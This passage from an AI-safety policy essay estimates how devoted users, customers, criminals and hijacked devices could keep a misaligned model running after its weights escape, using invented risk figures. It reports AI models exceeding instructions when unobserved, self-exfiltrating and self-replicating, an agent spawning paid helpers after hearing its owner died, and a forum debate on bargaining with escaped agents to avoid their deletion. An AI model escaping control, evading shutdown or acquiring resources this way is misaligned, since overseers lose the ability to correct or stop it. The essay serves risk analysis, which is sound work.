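A retired model with more dangerous abilities would raise *m* but not *w*. Its fans could affect the outcome only after someone stole the model or its developer decided to publish it. The precaution is therefore to guard the archive and retest a model before agreeing to release it. The tests done at launch aren't enough, because people may have since found new ways to modify the model or better software to attach to it.

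The drawback is that someone who wants her old companion can't own it. Astral Codex Ten describes open weights as the only way a user can truly own an AI, rather than use it temporarily on a company's terms. A developer can lessen this drawback by continuing to serve old models that pass the tests.

Barnett wants governments to be able to stop the training of more powerful systems, but the rules he describes would let people keep using existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous. He expects that attachment to AI companions could be one source of public opposition to restraint. Letting users keep their companions would remove one reason for them to oppose it.

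### An open-weight model that companies host for profit

In one hypothetical case, an open-weight model writes good code and has a pleasant manner, and dozens of companies sell access to it. It also has a tendency that no one has caught in testing, such as exceeding its instructions when it judges that no one is checking.

Here *w* is 1 from the day of release, and *m* may be substantial. But *u* is close to zero, because the companies already run thousands of copies for customers who have no attachment to the model. The essay *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* compares being a good coding agent to holding down a job, because people will pay to keep a model running if it is useful enough. The copies wouldn't need to coordinate or share a goal.

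Fans would become more important if the hidden tendency came to light. Reputable companies would drop the model, and a government might ban it. Its most devoted users would keep running it, but so would criminals, researchers and firms that hadn't noticed the warning. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model that fits on a small, unmonitored group of chips. In that case the model would probably survive even without its fans.

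The main precaution has to come before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. The developer could run the new model on its own servers for some months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. Someone who wanted a private companion on her own computer would have to wait, and might never get that model.

Controls on hardware could affect her more. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to use cloud services instead, so that most chips stay in large data centres that governments can track. She would then depend on a hosting company, which could stop offering her model, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But limits that applied only to data-centre processors would not affect a small companion model running on an ordinary computer.

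### A frontier model its developer still runs

A current frontier model has the newest abilities, and researchers have had the least time to study it, so *m* may be higher than for a retired one. The developer already supplies the hardware, and supporters can hardly add to it. What they can do is delay a withdrawal, which gives the weights more time to get out. Their help therefore raises *w* instead of *u*, and the product becomes

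added risk ≈ *m* × (rise in *w*) × (chance of survival once out) × *L*.

A model could also escape its developer's control without leaving the developer's servers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of this risk in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. The company would then unknowingly host and pay for the rogue copies. Devoted users could contribute nothing, except perhaps by complaining when the company tried to shut everything down.

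A developer can prepare for those complaints by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger a withdrawal. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommend set procedures and regular exercises. Managers who have already agreed on a rule have less room to ask for another test because customers are angry.

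The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* proposes, as another precaution, that OpenAI be asked to show, after the attack on Hugging Face, that no copy of the model is running on someone else's computer, and that the same demand be made after every escape. Its author thinks a hidden copy is unlikely in the Hugging Face case. A developer probably couldn't prove beyond doubt that no outside copy exists, since ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. But the developer could let outside investigators examine its records of large data transfers.

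These precautions mean that ordinary users may lose a model without notice, sometimes because of a false alarm. Keeping an older, better-tested version ready would help people who use the model for work, but it would be less help to those who have grown attached to the new one.

### A stolen model that authorities are trying to remove

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates things AI agents have already done, such as breaking into systems and out of test environments, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026. A capable, misaligned model that runs on outside hardware while governments search for it is one of the hypothetical cases.

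Supporters could make the most difference in such a case, because the weights are already out and the model's survival is uncertain. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread if only a limited group had the weights, although it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. One host who refused to cooperate could undo months of the authorities' work.

The figures below are invented. They compare a stolen model with a popular open-weight model that is just as likely to be misaligned and just as dangerous if it survives.

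| Invented values | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and capable (*m*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weights outside the developer's control (*w*) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of survival without fans | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Chance of survival with fans | 0.985 | 0.45 |
| Rise due to fans (*u*) | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Catastrophe if it survives (*L*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk that fans add | 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 670 |
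| Total risk from the model | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 220 |

Fans add 30 times as much risk with the stolen model as with the open-weight model, entirely because of the difference in *u*. But the open-weight model is more than twice as dangerous overall because it would almost certainly survive without fans, so someone who looked only for devoted followings would worry about the less dangerous model.

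The comparison also assumes that the theft has happened. If the chance of a theft were 2%, *w* would be 0.02 and the fans' contribution would fall to about 1 in 33,000, which is less than fans add in the case of the open-weight model. With these figures, the stolen model's fans are the bigger concern only if the chance of a theft is above one in 30.

### Fans and other hosts

A model outside its developer's control could also get computers through paying customers, hired helpers or crime. Customers can provide far more than fans can, but only while the model is useful to them and legal to use. They have no reason to stay once a better product appears.

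Hired helpers need wages, so the model would need an income. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports a developer's apparently unverified account of telling several AI models that their owner had died. He says one of them opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 helper agents and won roughly $5 in online contests in 30 hours. At that rate it would earn about $122 a month, less than 1% of the rent for the eight-processor machine priced earlier. Six fans giving $20 each would provide almost as much as the model earned in a month. He says the agent stopped working when he cut off its internet connection and cloud services.

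A model can use stolen computing power without paying for it or getting anyone's consent. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI could run a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, with no central point where it could be shut off. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes an expert who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. By then, Anthropic had run a model across 15 cheap Android TV devices connected for an experiment, and it worked, but slowly, according to Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*.

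People disagree about how soon such a threat could become serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that sceptics replied that the agents in recent incidents were pursuing goals people had given them. One sceptic, the computing professor Vishal Misra, blames very lax security in the test environments. If Amodei is right, hijacked machines could soon provide far more hosting than fans could, and *u* would shrink.

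Fans' one advantage over all of these is that they may carry on after a ban without being paid. A devoted host might restart a copy whenever it failed and look after it for years. Models have been weak at this kind of upkeep. AISI found in 2025 that they were good at tasks involved in obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also lists lasting deployment among the remaining gaps, along with identity checks and realistic security.

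The gaps in what models can do alone are closing. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's best models in one controlled test of self-copying rose from 6% to 81% within a year. But copying itself once in a laboratory is easier for a model than staying online for months while people try to remove it, so a user willing to keep hosting it could still be useful.

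Fans lack scale and secrecy. Few could pay for more than one large machine. They also tend to be public about what they love, and the campaign for GPT-4o left tens of thousands of posts under its supporters' account names. Criminals, by contrast, have strong reasons to hide the machines they control. Fans are therefore better placed to preserve a few copies of a model after everyone else has given up than to help it expand.

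### Whether to hunt down every copy

If a dangerous model is running on outside hardware, there may be nobody with the authority to find and delete every copy. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), once self-copying agents have spread across many organisations' systems, no single party can enforce a shutdown. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike, whose argument appears in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, says the owners of the machines may be unresponsive or uncooperative. He thinks an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and hard to find.

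More drastic measures would hurt everyone. Barnett mentions a study of two last resorts, electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be certain to work.

A contributor to an online forum about AI safety argues that governments shouldn't try to delete every copy of a rogue AI. His example is a swarm of agents that has copied its weights to hacked data centres. He thinks there is a good chance that the agents aren't deeply hostile and only want more computing power to score well on the tasks their developer set, as their training encouraged them to. He argues that treating them as enemies would set a bad precedent and make later conflicts with AI worse. He would ask to speak to a representative, explain that the agents had committed crimes and frightened people, and ask them to return to the developer voluntarily, with a guarantee against deletion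 and perhaps some computing time of their own. He admits that panicking governments might not do this.

A critic replied that the offer would reward escape. If agents get concessions only when they have leverage, they have a reason to seek more of it, perhaps by threatening people with biological weapons. The proposal's author accepts that this could happen with very ruthless agents, but thinks a deal is usually worth the risk. He points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face avoided even mild manipulation. Another reader expects that hijacked data centres will more likely run open-weight models that criminals have stripped of their safeguards, and doubts that anyone could negotiate with those.

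The proposal is most attractive if the agents' motives are as harmless as its author hopes, but a model that wanted to survive would have good reason to claim harmless motives. No one could confirm that every copy had come back, either. Authorities could still talk to the agents while continuing to remove copies, and might learn something useful.

Sympathetic hosts would complicate both policies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. A server that a fan uses to run an AI companion might at first look like a criminal's, or like part of a foreign state's operation, and a government that mistook it for a foreign state's could start a crisis with that country.

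A deletion campaign would also give fans a reason to hide their copies, especially if they believed that deletion kills the model. In a negotiation, a fan who has hosted the model and talked to it for months could carry messages or persuade it to return, but he might also hold out for better terms. And if escaped models were known to receive guaranteed computing time, a fan who wanted a secure future for his favourite would have a reason to help it escape.

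Authorities could make their offer to the hosts instead. Anyone who promptly handed over a copy wouldn't be prosecuted for hosting it, and the government would store the weights offline rather than destroy them. Offering storage would give a model less to gain from escaping than offering computing time would. As with retired models, storage wouldn't satisfy hosts who want to keep talking to the model, though a safe model with a similar character might help a little.

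The authorities would still have to find the machines. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources, which could mean that hosting companies check who rents large machines and what they run. A woman with a lawful AI companion on a rented server would lose some privacy. If she had trained it to sound like the stolen model, an investigator might mistake it for that model. Comparing the weights would clear her, but the investigator would first have to search a machine that might also hold a year of her private conversations.
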